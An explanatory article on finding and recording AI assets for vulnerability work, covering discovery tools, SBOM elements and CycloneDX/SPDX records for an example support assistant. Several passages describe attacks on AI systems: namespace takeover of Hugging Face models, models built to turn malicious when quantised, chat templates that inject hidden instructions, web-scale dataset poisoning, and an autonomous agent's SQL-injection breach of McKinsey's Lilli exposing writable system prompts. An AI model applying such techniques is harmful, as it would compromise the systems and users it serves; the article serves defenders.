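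Model weights are often stored where scanners don't look. Hugging Face's libraries save downloads in a hidden cache folder belonging to the user who ran the program. Engineers often keep container images small by leaving out the weights and having the container fetch them from cloud storage when it starts. A scan of the image then finds the serving software, such as vLLM, but not the model. A cloud inventory lists the storage bucket, but usually not the files in it.

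Prompts are hard to recognise because they are ordinary text. According to *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), developers typically embed them in variables, functions or configuration settings, with placeholders that the program fills in at run time. A package scanner can't distinguish such a string from an error message. Prompts stored in their own files are easier to find, and *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of prompt-application repositories favoured one prompt per file. But if the appliance company's support managers edit the system prompt on a dashboard that saves it to a database, searching the code won't find it.

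Vector stores are usually in an inventory, but under the wrong heading. The company's asset list may class a PostgreSQL server as customer data without recording that an assistant puts its contents into a model's input. A hosted model leaves even fewer traces, only a network address, an access key and a model name in a setting. The client library in the SBOM does not always identify the provider, because many providers, and vLLM, accept requests in OpenAI's format.

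Responsibility is also divided. A data scientist picks the model, an engineer runs the server, support staff write the prompt and the security team keeps the inventory. Each may reasonably assume that someone else has listed the model.

Surveys suggest that such gaps are common, but the figures are weak. Checkmarx, a security vendor, found that 43 per cent of teams had no formal governance over which AI components developers can use, according to CIO Influence. That is only indirect evidence about inventories, because a team can keep a good inventory without such rules, or have rules that nobody follows. Xygeni, another vendor, cites a 2026 survey of security leaders in which only 19 per cent of organisations reported full visibility of their AI use. Both companies sell inventory products, and respondents can't report assets they don't know about. Yasmin and colleagues provide better evidence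 because they looked at the code.

### What four open tools detect

Syft, Anchore's open-source SBOM generator, can list some models. Anchore's *Capabilities* names two supported formats, safetensors and GGUF, which is popular for quantised models. Syft added GGUF support in November 2025, according to its release notes. A developer on Anchore's forum had also mentioned ONNX, another model format, but the current list does not include it. Syft can also scan a model stored in a container registry, as Anchore shows with a copy of Llama 3.2.

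Anchore describes vulnerability scanning for AI models as "Unsupported at this time", so its scanner, Grype, reports no vulnerabilities for any model in the SBOM. The commercial scanner JFrog Xray has the same limit. JFrog's *ML Models* lists model identification as a feature but not CVE detection. A clean result from either tool is therefore not evidence that a model has no known vulnerabilities.

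Trivy is a popular open-source vulnerability scanner. Its *Programming Language* page lists the files it reads. These are mostly lock files in a code repository and the metadata of installed packages in a container image, and none is a model file.

cdxgen produces SBOMs in CycloneDX, a widely used standard format. Its AI coverage changed in June 2026, so older advice about it is out of date. Before then, cdxgen's documentation warned that asking for components of the type `machine-learning-model` only filtered the results and did not start a search for models. A user who set the filter could get an empty list and conclude that the project used no AI. Version 12.5.1 added a real AI mode, `-t ai`. According to the release notes in GitHub's *chore(deps): bump @cyclonedx/cdxgen from 12.2.0 to 12.5.1* (2026), it also gives the exact place in the code for JavaScript and Python projects.

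cdxgen can also list instruction files for AI agents, which are a kind of prompt. Its audit rules flag files that contain hidden characters or passwords, or that mention tool servers missing from the rest of the SBOM. One rule includes instructions for leaving these files out of a "package-only" SBOM, so a team that receives an SBOM should ask whether the supplier left them out.

The AIBOM Generator from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and tools, is useful for documenting a model that an organisation has already found, but it does not discover models. According to OWASP's page for the tool, the user enters the name or address of a model on Hugging Face. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports that the generator then collects the model's public metadata, model card, licence and configuration.

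The table applies the four tools to the appliance company's assistant.

| Tool | What it would find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | The Python packages, the base model, and the quantised copy if it is a GGUF file | The German adapter, which is a pickle file; the prompt; the vector store; the hosted model |
| Trivy | The Python packages, including Starlette and vLLM | All the AI assets |
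| cdxgen with `-t ai` | AI use that is visible in the Python code | A prompt in a database, and probably any model whose name the program reads from a setting |
| OWASP AIBOM Generator | Public details of the base model, once someone enters its name | Anything the company does not already know about, and the in-house adapter, which has no public page |

### A search in six steps

No single tool finds every AI asset, so an organisation has to combine several kinds of search. The work starts with code, which supplies names to look for later, and ends with interviews, because people answer better when shown a specific list.

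**Search the code.** Yasmin and colleagues worked from a set of "signatures", each of which pairs a library import with the function that loads a model. A simple version is:

`git grep -nE "from_pretrained\(|torch\.load\(|SentenceTransformer\("`

Teams also need to search deployment scripts for commands such as `vllm serve` and for hosted-model names beginning with `gpt-`, `claude-` or `gemini-`. The tool described in SafeDep's *Generate an AI BOM with vet* automates part of this search by matching calls to known AI libraries and recording the file and line of each match.

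This search finds models that a program will load but has not yet downloaded. It misses names that come from a variable, a setting or the command line. Yasmin and colleagues had to trace these names by hand, and they also followed the chain of functions that led to each loading call. In their pilot, more than 95 per cent of model-related activity was within three or four calls of the loading point, so the tracing is usually short. The search also misses notebooks not committed to the repository, and it turns up old code that no longer runs.

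**Scanning disks and containers by file type** can reasonably start with file extensions, but they are ambiguous. Sonatype's *Details for Hugging Face support* lists `.bin` for PyTorch, OpenVINO and MLC-LLM models, and many unrelated programs also use it. Some model files have no extension. For example, Ollama, which runs models on personal computers, names its weight files after their hashes.

Reading the start of each file is more reliable. A GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF", and a safetensors file has an opening brace as its ninth byte. AIROM, a small open-source scanner, identifies weights this way without loading them, which is the safe way to handle pickle files. The scan should not skip small files, since an adapter may be only a few megabytes. Looking for `adapter_config.json` helps find adapters, since it usually accompanies them.

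The scan should include running containers, their attached storage and the Hugging Face cache, whose folder names give the publisher, model and exact revision. It would find the German adapter and the quantised copy, but would miss hosted models, machines that are switched off and containers that have already deleted their weights. It would also pick up downloads that no system uses. Checking the files for malicious code is a separate test.

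**Registry and download logs** reveal short-lived models that a disk scan misses. Some organisations route downloads from Hugging Face through an internal server, which logs the model, the date and the account. Many also keep a registry of the models they train. The account name suggests whom to ask about each model. These records do not cover files that someone downloaded directly or copied from a colleague, and a log entry does not show that anybody used the model.

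**Outbound traffic and bills can reveal the use of hosted models.** Network logs show connections to addresses such as `api.openai.com`. Encryption hides the rest of the request, including the model's name, and the address may not reveal the model's supplier, since a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock offers models from many suppliers at one address. The provider's usage records can identify the model, as can the logs of a gateway such as LiteLLM if the company runs one.

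Bills reveal systems whose traffic never crosses the company's network, such as a website hosted elsewhere. They miss free accounts and accounts that employees pay for themselves, though some of the paid ones show up in expense claims. Neither bills nor network traffic reveals a model inside another company's product. If the company's help-desk software has its own assistant, the supplier's servers call the model and the supplier pays for those calls.

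**List the databases that hold vectors and prompts.** Dedicated vector databases are fairly easy to recognise, and SCANOSS's ai-finder looks for seven vector-search products, including Chroma, Pinecone and Qdrant. An administrator can then have each one list its collections. General-purpose databases take more work. In PostgreSQL with the pgvector extension, this query finds the relevant columns:

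`SELECT table_schema, table_name, column_name FROM information_schema.columns WHERE udt_name IN ('vector', 'halfvec');`

A search for vector columns has to run in every database on the server, because each database lists only its own columns. The search will miss vectors that a developer saved as plain arrays, and any index that a program rebuilds in memory whenever it starts.

The same visit is a good time to search text columns for prompts, using openings such as "You are a" or words that the known prompts share. The scanner in Cisco's *AI BOM* looks for prompts in code, containers and cloud environments and uses a language model to help classify what it finds. That should catch more unusually worded prompts than a fixed search, but also mislabel some other text as prompts.

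**Owner interviews.** By now the security team can ask owners specific questions, such as who maintains a particular model and whether anything still uses it. These get better answers than "Do you use AI?", because a support manager who edits a prompt every week may not think of it as an AI asset. Interviews find prompts in suppliers' dashboards, models on laptops and tools that a team plans to launch next month. They miss what people have forgotten or would rather not admit, so it helps to promise that nobody will get into trouble for reporting an unapproved model. Each confirmed asset needs an inventory entry with enough detail to match it to an advisory.

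### Estimating what is still missing

The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many assets both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a large organisation wants to know how many models it holds on its machines. A disk scan finds 60. Traffic logs of downloads and calls to its internal model servers show 45, including 30 that the scan also found.

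- models seen: 60 + 45 − 30 = 75
- estimated total: 60 × 45 / 30 = 90

The disk scan found 60 models, including 30 of the 45 in the traffic logs, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the models, the total is about 90. The scan and the logs together found 75, so about 15 are still missing. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. A standard formula gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 77 to 102 for the total, so between 2 and 27 models could be missing.

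The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a model in the traffic logs is as likely as any other to turn up in the disk scan. This is rarely quite true. Production models tend to be on servers that the organisation both scans and monitors, while both searches may miss a model on a researcher's laptop. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If another 40 models were on laptops that neither search could reach, the three counts and the estimate of 90 would not change, but the real total would be at least 115.

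The estimate can also be too high if some models appear in only one source, because the overlap is then too small. Containers that delete their weights appear only in the traffic, and models that people copy by hand appear only on disk. Counting hosted models by mistake has the same effect, because a disk scan can't find them. If 10 of the 45 models in the logs were hosted, the estimate for the organisation's own machines would fall to 60 × 35 / 30 = 70.

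Inconsistent names cause a similar error. If five more models were in both lists under different names, the overlap should have been 35 and the estimate about 77. The team therefore has to decide beforehand whether a quantised copy counts as a separate model. It also has to use logs and scans from about the same period.

Once the team has removed hosted models and matched the names, the greater risk is probably that the estimate is too low, because whatever hides a model from one search often hides it from the other. The team can check the estimate by interviewing a sample of teams. If they name 30 models and only 20 are among the 75 already seen, the searches have found about two-thirds of the models, not the five-sixths that the first estimate implied, and the total is nearer 75 × 30 / 20, or about 112. The locations of the ten new models can also guide the next search. If eight are on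 laptops, the next disk scan should include laptops.

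## What to record about models and adapters

After a search finds a model, someone has to record enough about it to match it to an advisory that may arrive a year later. If the appliance company had listed its quantised copy as "4-bit model, small server", an advisory giving the volunteer's account name and an upload date would not have matched any inventory entry, even though the company had the file.

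Several governments now agree on what such an entry should contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* with the European Commission. An SBOM for AI adds models, datasets and related information to an ordinary SBOM. The list has 50 elements, none of them compulsory, in seven clusters: ten on the SBOM document itself, nine on the AI system as a whole, thirteen on each model, ten on each dataset, two on infrastructure, four on security and two on performance.

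### The thirteen model elements

| Element | Use in vulnerability work |
|---|---|
| Model name | A person can recognise the model in an advisory or ask a colleague about it. |
| Model identifier | A tool can look the model up by purl, CPE name, commit hash or similar. |
| Model version | Separates affected releases from unaffected ones. |
| Model timestamp | Stands in for a version when the publisher has none, or when an advisory gives dates. |
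| Model producer | Whom to ask about a flaw, and whom to tell about one. |
| Model description | Holds the lineage, the known weaknesses and the libraries the model needs. |
| Model hash value | Shows whether a file is the one an advisory describes. |
| Model hash algorithm | Lets someone recompute the hash and compare. |
| Model properties | Architecture and size, which help to judge whether an attack on similar models applies. |
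| Model input-output properties | What an attacker can send, such as images or very long texts. |
| Model training properties | Whether a flaw linked to one training method could be present. |
| Model license | Whether the organisation may alter the model and pass on a repaired copy. |
| Model external references | Links to the model card and papers, where a publisher may post warnings. |

This scheme handles lineage poorly because it puts it in the same description element as known limitations and library dependencies. If all of that is written as one paragraph of prose, no tool can use it to trace a model to its base model.

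The security cluster adds a "vulnerability referencing" element, which links to databases showing whether known vulnerabilities in the model or system are exploitable. A fixed link to the supplier's security page is enough. Linking to this information instead of listing it is reasonable, because an SBOM describes a product at one moment and a list of vulnerabilities would soon be out of date. However, a person or program still has to check the link regularly. Another element links to the producer's `security.txt`, a standard file that gives the address for reporting flaws.

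### What the general SBOM list already covers

The general SBOM minimum elements from CISA and its partners, dated July 2026, have no fields specific to AI. The list has 17 data fields, up from seven in 2021 according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. Nine describe the SBOM document and eight describe a component.

Seven of the thirteen model elements in the G7 list (name, identifier, version, producer, hash value, hash algorithm and licence) are the general component fields with the word "model" in front. The other six are the timestamp, the description, the three sets of properties and the external references. A team that already keeps good software SBOMs therefore has fields for most of the information that identifies a model.

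The two lists define relationships differently, which matters for lineage. In the general list, two components are related if one "is necessary for the operation of the other". That covers an adapter, which does nothing without its base model. But a quantised copy runs without the original, so an SBOM built to the general list could leave the original out. Model inventories need the wider G7 definition, which also covers a component that is "largely derived" from another.

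The two lists also differ on producers. The general list specifies one producer for each component, while the G7 list allows several, such as the company that trained a model and the one that fine-tuned it. Under the G7 list, the record for the quantised copy could name the base model's publisher alongside the volunteer, and a reader might then assume that the publisher vouches for the file. It is safer to name only the volunteer as producer and list the base model's publisher in the lineage.

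When a field is empty, whoever writes the SBOM should state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld. This rule is in the general list, but it should be used more with models than it probably will be. The distinction matters after an incident, because a publisher that keeps its training data secret could answer a question about it, while a volunteer who never knew what was in the data could not.

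An entry can follow the G7 list and still be of little use. The list permits an entry with a name, a purl without a commit, the version "unknown", the hash of one file and a paragraph of description, but the appliance company couldn't use that entry to identify exactly which weights it runs.

### Why a name does not identify a model

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account and a repository, as in `Qwen/Qwen-7B`. The repository is a folder, and the version-control program Git records each saved state of it as a commit, identified by a 40-character hash calculated from the contents and history. A program that loads a model by name normally gets the latest commit, so two servers started a month apart may run different weights under the same name.

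A purl can fix the commit. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, which appeared in March 2026, gives this example:

`pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@ef3c5c9c57b252f3149c1408daf4d649ec8b6c85`

Ecma International's *Package-URL specification* puts "@" before the version and "#" before a path inside the package. The path is necessary for repositories that hold several model files. `Qwen/Qwen3-8B-GGUF` has at least four quantisations of one model, and a purl that ends in `#Qwen3-8B-Q4_K_M.gguf` identifies one of them. The version is optional, and leaving it out makes sense in an advisory about every revision of a model, but not in an inventory.

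A new commit does not always mean new weights. For example, if the publisher corrects a spelling mistake in the model card, the commit changes but the weights do not. When the commit in an advisory differs from the one in the inventory, the team should compare the file hashes before concluding that it has a different model.

A model's name can also pass to someone else. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks, 2025) describes how this happens on Hugging Face. When a user deletes an account, someone else can register the same account name, create a repository with the old repository's name, and put other files in it. Every program that loads the model by name then fetches the new files. These programs fail between the deletion and the new registration, so an operator may notice. A takeover is harder to notice if the owner had already moved the model to another account, because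 Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and programs fetch the stranger's files without any failure in between.

Unit 42 showed that this works on large platforms. It registered abandoned names that were still in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, deployed the models from those catalogues, and ran its own code on both platforms. After Unit 42 reported the problem, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose original accounts no longer exist.

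Asking for a specific commit defeats the attack. The stranger's new repository does not contain the old commit, so the program gets an error. A stranger who had kept the old history could upload the original commit, but it would contain the original files. The program has to request the commit, for example with the `revision` argument of `from_pretrained`, because recording it in an inventory does not change what a server downloads. The appliance company should also keep its own copy of the German adapter. Otherwise, if the author deletes the account, the assistant will lose its German support the next time a container starts.

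The adapter the company trained itself has no public repository, so it has no Hugging Face purl. It needs an internal identifier that the company never reuses for another file. OWASP CycloneDX suggests that organisations register a prefix for such identifiers, with names like `acme:research:model:llm:id`.

### What to record about the files

The G7 list includes a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", and a producer could satisfy this with a single value. But the Qwen-7B repository splits its weights over eight files and also has a configuration file and several Python scripts. A hash of the first weight file would not cover the other seven or the scripts, which can run on the server if the loader's settings allow it. Every file needs its own hash. The team should calculate these from the files on its servers, because hashes copied from the publisher's page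 identify the publisher's files, which may differ from the company's copies.

The file format determines which loader flaws matter. CVE-2025-32434, the bypass of PyTorch's restricted mode, applies to the German adapter, which is a pickle file, but not to the base model, which is in safetensors. To judge the risk, the team needs to know the format, the program that opens the file, that program's version, whether restricted mode is on, and whether scripts from the repository may run. The G7 list includes frameworks and runtime environments in its infrastructure cluster, but it doesn't cover which of them opens which model.

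For a quantised model, the entry should give the quantisation method, the precision and who made the copy, because safety test results for the original may not hold for the copy. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes models built to behave normally at full precision but maliciously once a user quantises them with common methods.

The chat template is easy to overlook. It is a short text with placeholders that turns a conversation into the single string a model expects, with markers to show who is speaking. It may be in its own file, in the settings of the tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model), or inside a GGUF file. Anyone who can edit the template can add a hidden instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. Many templates are also small programs, written in Jinja, a templating language with loops and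 conditions. CVE-2024-34359, a flaw in the llama-cpp-python library, allowed a template inside a GGUF file to run commands on the machine that loaded the file.

OWASP CycloneDX reserves a property for the chat template, but its example value is only "ChatML", the name of a common format. An attacker could alter the template without changing that name, but a hash of the file that contains the template would show the change.

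Neither list has a field for where a model runs or who is responsible for it. An SBOM normally describes a product that a supplier ships to many customers, and the supplier doesn't know which servers they run it on. The organisation that runs the model needs both facts to assign someone to deal with a vulnerability match. It can keep them in the model's record or in a separate asset register, provided that both use the same identifier for the model. The owner should be a team or a role, since individuals change jobs.

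### The base model of an adapter

An adapter's two tables, *B* and *A*, are trained with the base weights *W* held fixed, so they suit only that *W*. If the base's publisher uploads improved weights *W′* under the same name, the shapes still match and the loader adds *B* × *A* to *W′* without an error. Nobody has tested the resulting model, *W′* + *B* × *A*. It may be only slightly worse at German, or it may have lost some of the refusals that the publisher trained into the base.

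An adapter's entry therefore needs to include the base model its author trained it on, down to the commit, and the base model the company runs it on. These are often different. For example, if the smaller server applied the German adapter to the 4-bit copy, the adapter would run on rounded weights from another publisher.

The usual files do not always contain this information. PEFT, a widely used library for training adapters, writes an `adapter_config.json` with the name of the base model and a field for its revision, which an author can leave empty. On Hugging Face, a publisher can name the base model in the header of the model card and indicate whether the new model is an adapter, a fine-tuned version, a quantised copy or a merge of several models. This entry is optional and gives the base model's name but not its commit.

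Some users merge an adapter into its base model by adding the adapter's changes to the base model's weights once and saving the result. This produces an ordinary model file with no sign of which base model and adapter it came from. That information is difficult to recover unless someone recorded it before the merge.

### A record for the support assistant

The record below describes the appliance company's base model and its German adapter in CycloneDX 1.7. The names and hashes are invented. The base model has a single weight file, and links are relative to its repository, to keep the record short.

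```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "operations" }],
    "authors": [{ "name": "Appliance company, security team" }],
    "component": {
      "type": "application", "bom-ref": "assistant",
      "name": "support-assistant", "version": "2026.12"
    }
  },
  "components": [
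    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "base",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Lab" },
      "name": "example-lab/base-8b",
      "version": "4f1c9a7e2b8d05c6a3e914f7d20b8c5e6a7f3d19",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-8b@4f1c9a7e2b8d05c6a3e914f7d20b8c5e6a7f3d19",
      "description": "General chat model. Publisher reports weak refusals in German.",
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
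      "externalReferences": [
        { "type": "model-card", "url": "README.md" },
        { "type": "advisories", "url": "SECURITY.md" }
      ],
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "approach": { "type": "self-supervised" },
          "task": "text-generation",
          "architectureFamily": "transformer",
          "modelArchitecture": "LlamaForCausalLM",
          "inputs": [{ "format": "text" }],
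          "outputs": [{ "format": "text" }]
        }
      },
      "components": [
        { "type": "file", "name": "model.safetensors", "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "9c3e71d05ba84f26e81f0a6cd7b5924e37ad60f2c98b1e540d6fb7a3512ce894" }] },
        { "type": "file", "name": "config.json", "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "1bd45e90a73cf8264d0e9b71c58af362e017b94c6da2853fd8710c5b9e46af23" }] },
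        { "type": "file", "name": "tokenizer.json", "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "70ac2fe819b653d48e05c79a31fd6b42a49c5e07f1832db65fe03891c27a4bd6" }] },
        { "type": "file", "name": "chat_template.jinja", "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "c6580f9d3be172a415f78c2ed064b93a8b21ed570ac946fe937db01c68f52ae4" }] }
      ],
      "properties": [
        { "name": "appliance:released", "value": "2026-02-10" },
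        { "name": "appliance:format", "value": "safetensors" },
        { "name": "appliance:quantisation", "value": "none (16-bit)" },
        { "name": "appliance:repository-scripts", "value": "not allowed" },
        { "name": "appliance:deployed-on", "value": "main server" },
        { "name": "appliance:owner", "value": "machine-learning team" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
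      "bom-ref": "adapter-de",
      "authors": [{ "name": "hanna-k" }],
      "name": "hanna-k/base-8b-german",
      "version": "b27e4d9013fa6c58e1d70942bc8f36a5de710c4b",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/hanna-k/base-8b-german@b27e4d9013fa6c58e1d70942bc8f36a5de710c4b",
      "description": "Low-rank adapter for German. Training data unknown.",
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "name": "Unknown" } }],
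      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "example-lab/base-8b",
            "version": "4f1c9a7e2b8d05c6a3e914f7d20b8c5e6a7f3d19",
            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-8b@4f1c9a7e2b8d05c6a3e914f7d20b8c5e6a7f3d19"
          }
        ],
        "notes": "Author names the base but no commit. Inferred: its weight file has had the same hash since release."
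      },
      "components": [
        { "type": "file", "name": "adapter_model.bin", "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "d30b68f5c19e274ab854ef027d96ca315a3fc48d10e7b269761ead5cf08349db" }] },
        { "type": "file", "name": "adapter_config.json", "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "2e97b14a6fc0d835f9431d86ae507bc26ce809f4b35d711aa04f92dc378e650b" }] }
      ],
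      "properties": [
        { "name": "appliance:uploaded", "value": "2026-04-22" },
        { "name": "appliance:format", "value": "pickle" },
        { "name": "appliance:restricted-loading", "value": "on" },
        { "name": "appliance:deployed-on", "value": "main server" },
        { "name": "appliance:owner", "value": "machine-learning team" }
      ]
    },
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "vllm", "name": "vllm",
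      "version": "0.11.0", "purl": "pkg:pypi/vllm@0.11.0" },
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "torch", "name": "torch",
      "version": "2.8.0", "purl": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.8.0" }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "assistant", "dependsOn": ["base", "adapter-de", "vllm"] },
    { "ref": "base", "dependsOn": ["vllm"] },
    { "ref": "adapter-de", "dependsOn": ["base", "torch"] },
    { "ref": "vllm", "dependsOn": ["torch"] }
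  ],
  "compositions": [
    { "aggregate": "complete", "assemblies": ["base", "adapter-de"] }
  ]
}
```

The adapter's link to its base appears twice. `pedigree` records what its author made it from, and `dependencies` records what it needs to run. An entry for the quantised copy would list the original only under `pedigree`. The `dependencies` block also connects each model to its loader, which makes it possible to trace a new flaw in PyTorch's pickle loading to the German adapter.

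The `compositions` block declares both file lists complete, so if a Python script later appears in the base model's folder, the company knows it does not belong there.

The company added the properties that begin with `appliance:` because CycloneDX 1.7 has no dedicated fields for most of these facts. Other organisations' tools will ignore these properties or show them as plain text. The company should delete the server names and owners before sharing the file outside the company.

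### The same facts in SPDX, and which versions to use

The other widely used format is SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. SPDX 3 stores a record as separate elements joined by named relationships. A model is an `AIPackage`, a kind of software package with extra fields. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, by nd-crane, lists some of these fields, including the model's type, limitations and energy consumption. The purl and the commit go into the ordinary package fields, and each file becomes an element with its own hash. A `descendantOf` relationship from the adapter to the base records the lineage, and a `dependsOn` relationship shows that the adapter needs the base to run.

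SPDX's *AI*, which defines these fields, requires each `AIPackage` to have exactly one relationship giving the licence that the record's author concluded applies. The German adapter has no stated licence, so its relationship would point to a standard value meaning that the author makes no claim about the licence.

SPDX and CycloneDX can hold much the same information about the German adapter. SPDX is more convenient for long chains of derived models, because a tool can follow one type of relationship from element to element. CycloneDX is easier to read and write by hand. The choice usually depends on which format the organisation's scanner accepts.

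Both standards are about to change. According to OWASP CycloneDX's release history, CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in June 2023, and version 1.7 came out in October 2025. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made 1.7 a formal standard that December. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, version 2.0 is due in autumn 2026, Ecma's approval is expected in December, and existing SBOMs will continue to work. In the new version, each finding records the technique used, the degree of confidence and the name of whoever made it. These fields would suit the German adapter's inferred base commit, which is now in a free-text note.

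The SPDX version to use is 3.0.1. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for 3.1 in January, for testing only, and SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final version by late October. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the candidate updates the AI and dataset profiles and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. Version 3.0 is going through international standardisation and is at the draft stage (ISO, 2026).

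### Dataset fields that help to trace poisoning

Four of the ten dataset elements help when a source of training data turns out to be poisoned: the identifier, hash, provenance and dependency relationship. The dependency relationship shows whether one dataset derives from another. The other elements, such as the licence and statistical properties, serve different purposes.

Suppose an intruder used a support agent's account in March to plant several hundred misleading replies. If the record for the company's in-house adapter gives the source of its training data and the dates of the replies used, the company can see at once whether the training data included replies from March. It can then use the hash to confirm that the file in its archive is the one it trained on, and search that file for the planted text.

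A dataset identifier without a hash is weak evidence of which web data a model was trained on. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever trains a model downloads the images later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some domains in these lists had expired and anyone could buy them. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the 400 million images in LAION-400M for 60 dollars. Two teams that used "LAION-400M" on different dates may therefore have trained on different images. Hashing the downloaded data, rather than the address list, would distinguish the two sets of images.

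OWASP CycloneDX lets you record a dataset inside the model's entry or as a separate component that models refer to. Separate components are better for tracing, because every model trained on a dataset then points to the same entry.

### How complete the available documentation is

Much of this information has to come from publishers, and their documentation is uneven. Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined model cards on Hugging Face in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024). Publishers filled in the training section most consistently and left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty most often. A publisher would mention a known weakness under limitations, so gaps there hurt vulnerability work more than the overall picture suggests. The study counted which sections contained text but did not test whether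 the text was true.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used lineage metadata to build family trees from 1.86 million Hugging Face models. It also found that model cards tend to become shorter over successive generations and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A derived model is therefore likely to have poorer documentation than its parent, although its users have more to find out. The trees include only links that publishers declared or that the metadata otherwise revealed, so they do not show how many models have undeclared parents.

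Dataset metadata may be worse. For *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. On popular hosting sites, over 70 per cent of the licences were missing and over half of those given were wrong. Licences have no direct bearing on poisoning, but hosting sites ask for them prominently and companies have legal reasons to check them. Provenance gets less attention, so it is unlikely to be recorded more reliably.

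Generated AI bills of materials have the same gaps. OWASP's AIBOM Generator relies on public information, so it can't supply a base commit that the author never published. Pitloom, which SPDX added to its list of tools in October 2026, extracts metadata from model files, including PyTorch, ONNX and safetensors files. That should be more dependable for facts such as the format, since the file is what the organisation runs. But a safetensors file doesn't have to contain any information about its parent models, and its optional metadata is only what the author wrote.

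A filled-in field may also be too vague to use. In the lineage example in OWASP CycloneDX's guide, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 from the company Unsloth has the revision "1.0.0", which could at best be a Git tag that its owner can move to another commit. The entry for Meta's original has no revision. A completeness score that counts filled fields would give this record full marks for lineage, although it matches every version that Meta has published under that name. Another example in the guide has a commit hash of 39 characters instead of 40, so a tool that requires an exact match would not find the model.

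The team can establish most of the fields from its own servers, including the hashes, the format, the loader, the chat template, the location and the owner. It depends on other people for lineage and training data, and should ask for these when it downloads the model, because the volunteer who made the quantised copy may have deleted their account by the following year.

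## What to record about prompts, vector stores and hosted models

The G7 minimum elements include nothing for a system prompt, and a vector store fits only under "databases", an example of a system component. A company could follow the list correctly and leave its vector store out of the dataset section. The list does mention "context extension" as a use of a dataset, but the phrase appears among training uses and normally means training a model to handle longer inputs, not adding documents to a model's input when an application runs. The model elements apply to hosted models, though the customer has to mark the hash as unknown because it never holds the file.

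The group also considered adding an element for how much an AI system can decide by itself, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but did not add one. The list is likely to be revised, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. For now, organisations have to design these records themselves.

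### Is a prompt code, configuration or data?

CycloneDX's component type for data has subtypes for source code, configuration and datasets, and a prompt could reasonably go under any of them. A prompt resembles code because changing one sentence can change what the program does for every user. It resembles configuration because staff can edit it without releasing new software. It also resembles data because the appliance company stores it as a row of text in a database.

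Whether a prompt is treated as code, configuration or data usually determines who keeps track of it. Engineers review and test code before each release, while an operations team logs configuration changes, often without testing them. A database administrator backs up data, but nobody checks individual rows. Prompts that support managers edit on a dashboard tend to be treated as data, which is the least suitable of the three because a prompt can change how the model behaves.

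It is better to decide how to control a prompt by what it does than by where it is stored. Suppose a company lets its assistant issue refunds, and someone changes the limit in the prompt from €50 to €500. The assistant could start offering every customer larger refunds, just as if an engineer had changed the program. Each change to the prompt therefore needs a review and a test before it goes live, even if managers keep editing the prompt in their dashboard. The support team can own the wording while the security team maintains the prompt's record.

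The drawback is that a manager who used to correct a sentence in a minute now has to wait for a colleague. That wait would be excessive for a change to opening hours, so the company should move such facts into ordinary settings that the program inserts into the prompt, and strictly control the remaining text.

### The prompts in McKinsey's Lilli

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security start-up used its autonomous agent to attack Lilli, the consulting firm's internal assistant, on 28 February 2026. Starting with only a domain name, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Of these, 22 required no login, including one that saved users' searches to a database. That endpoint handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields directly into its SQL command, so an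 attacker could put SQL in a field name. Within two hours, according to CodeWall, the agent could read and write the entire production database.

The same database held Lilli's system prompts. An attacker could have rewritten them with a single request, with no new release or changed file to alert McKinsey's engineers. CodeWall does not claim that anyone did. McKinsey closed the open endpoints on 2 March, a day after receiving the report.

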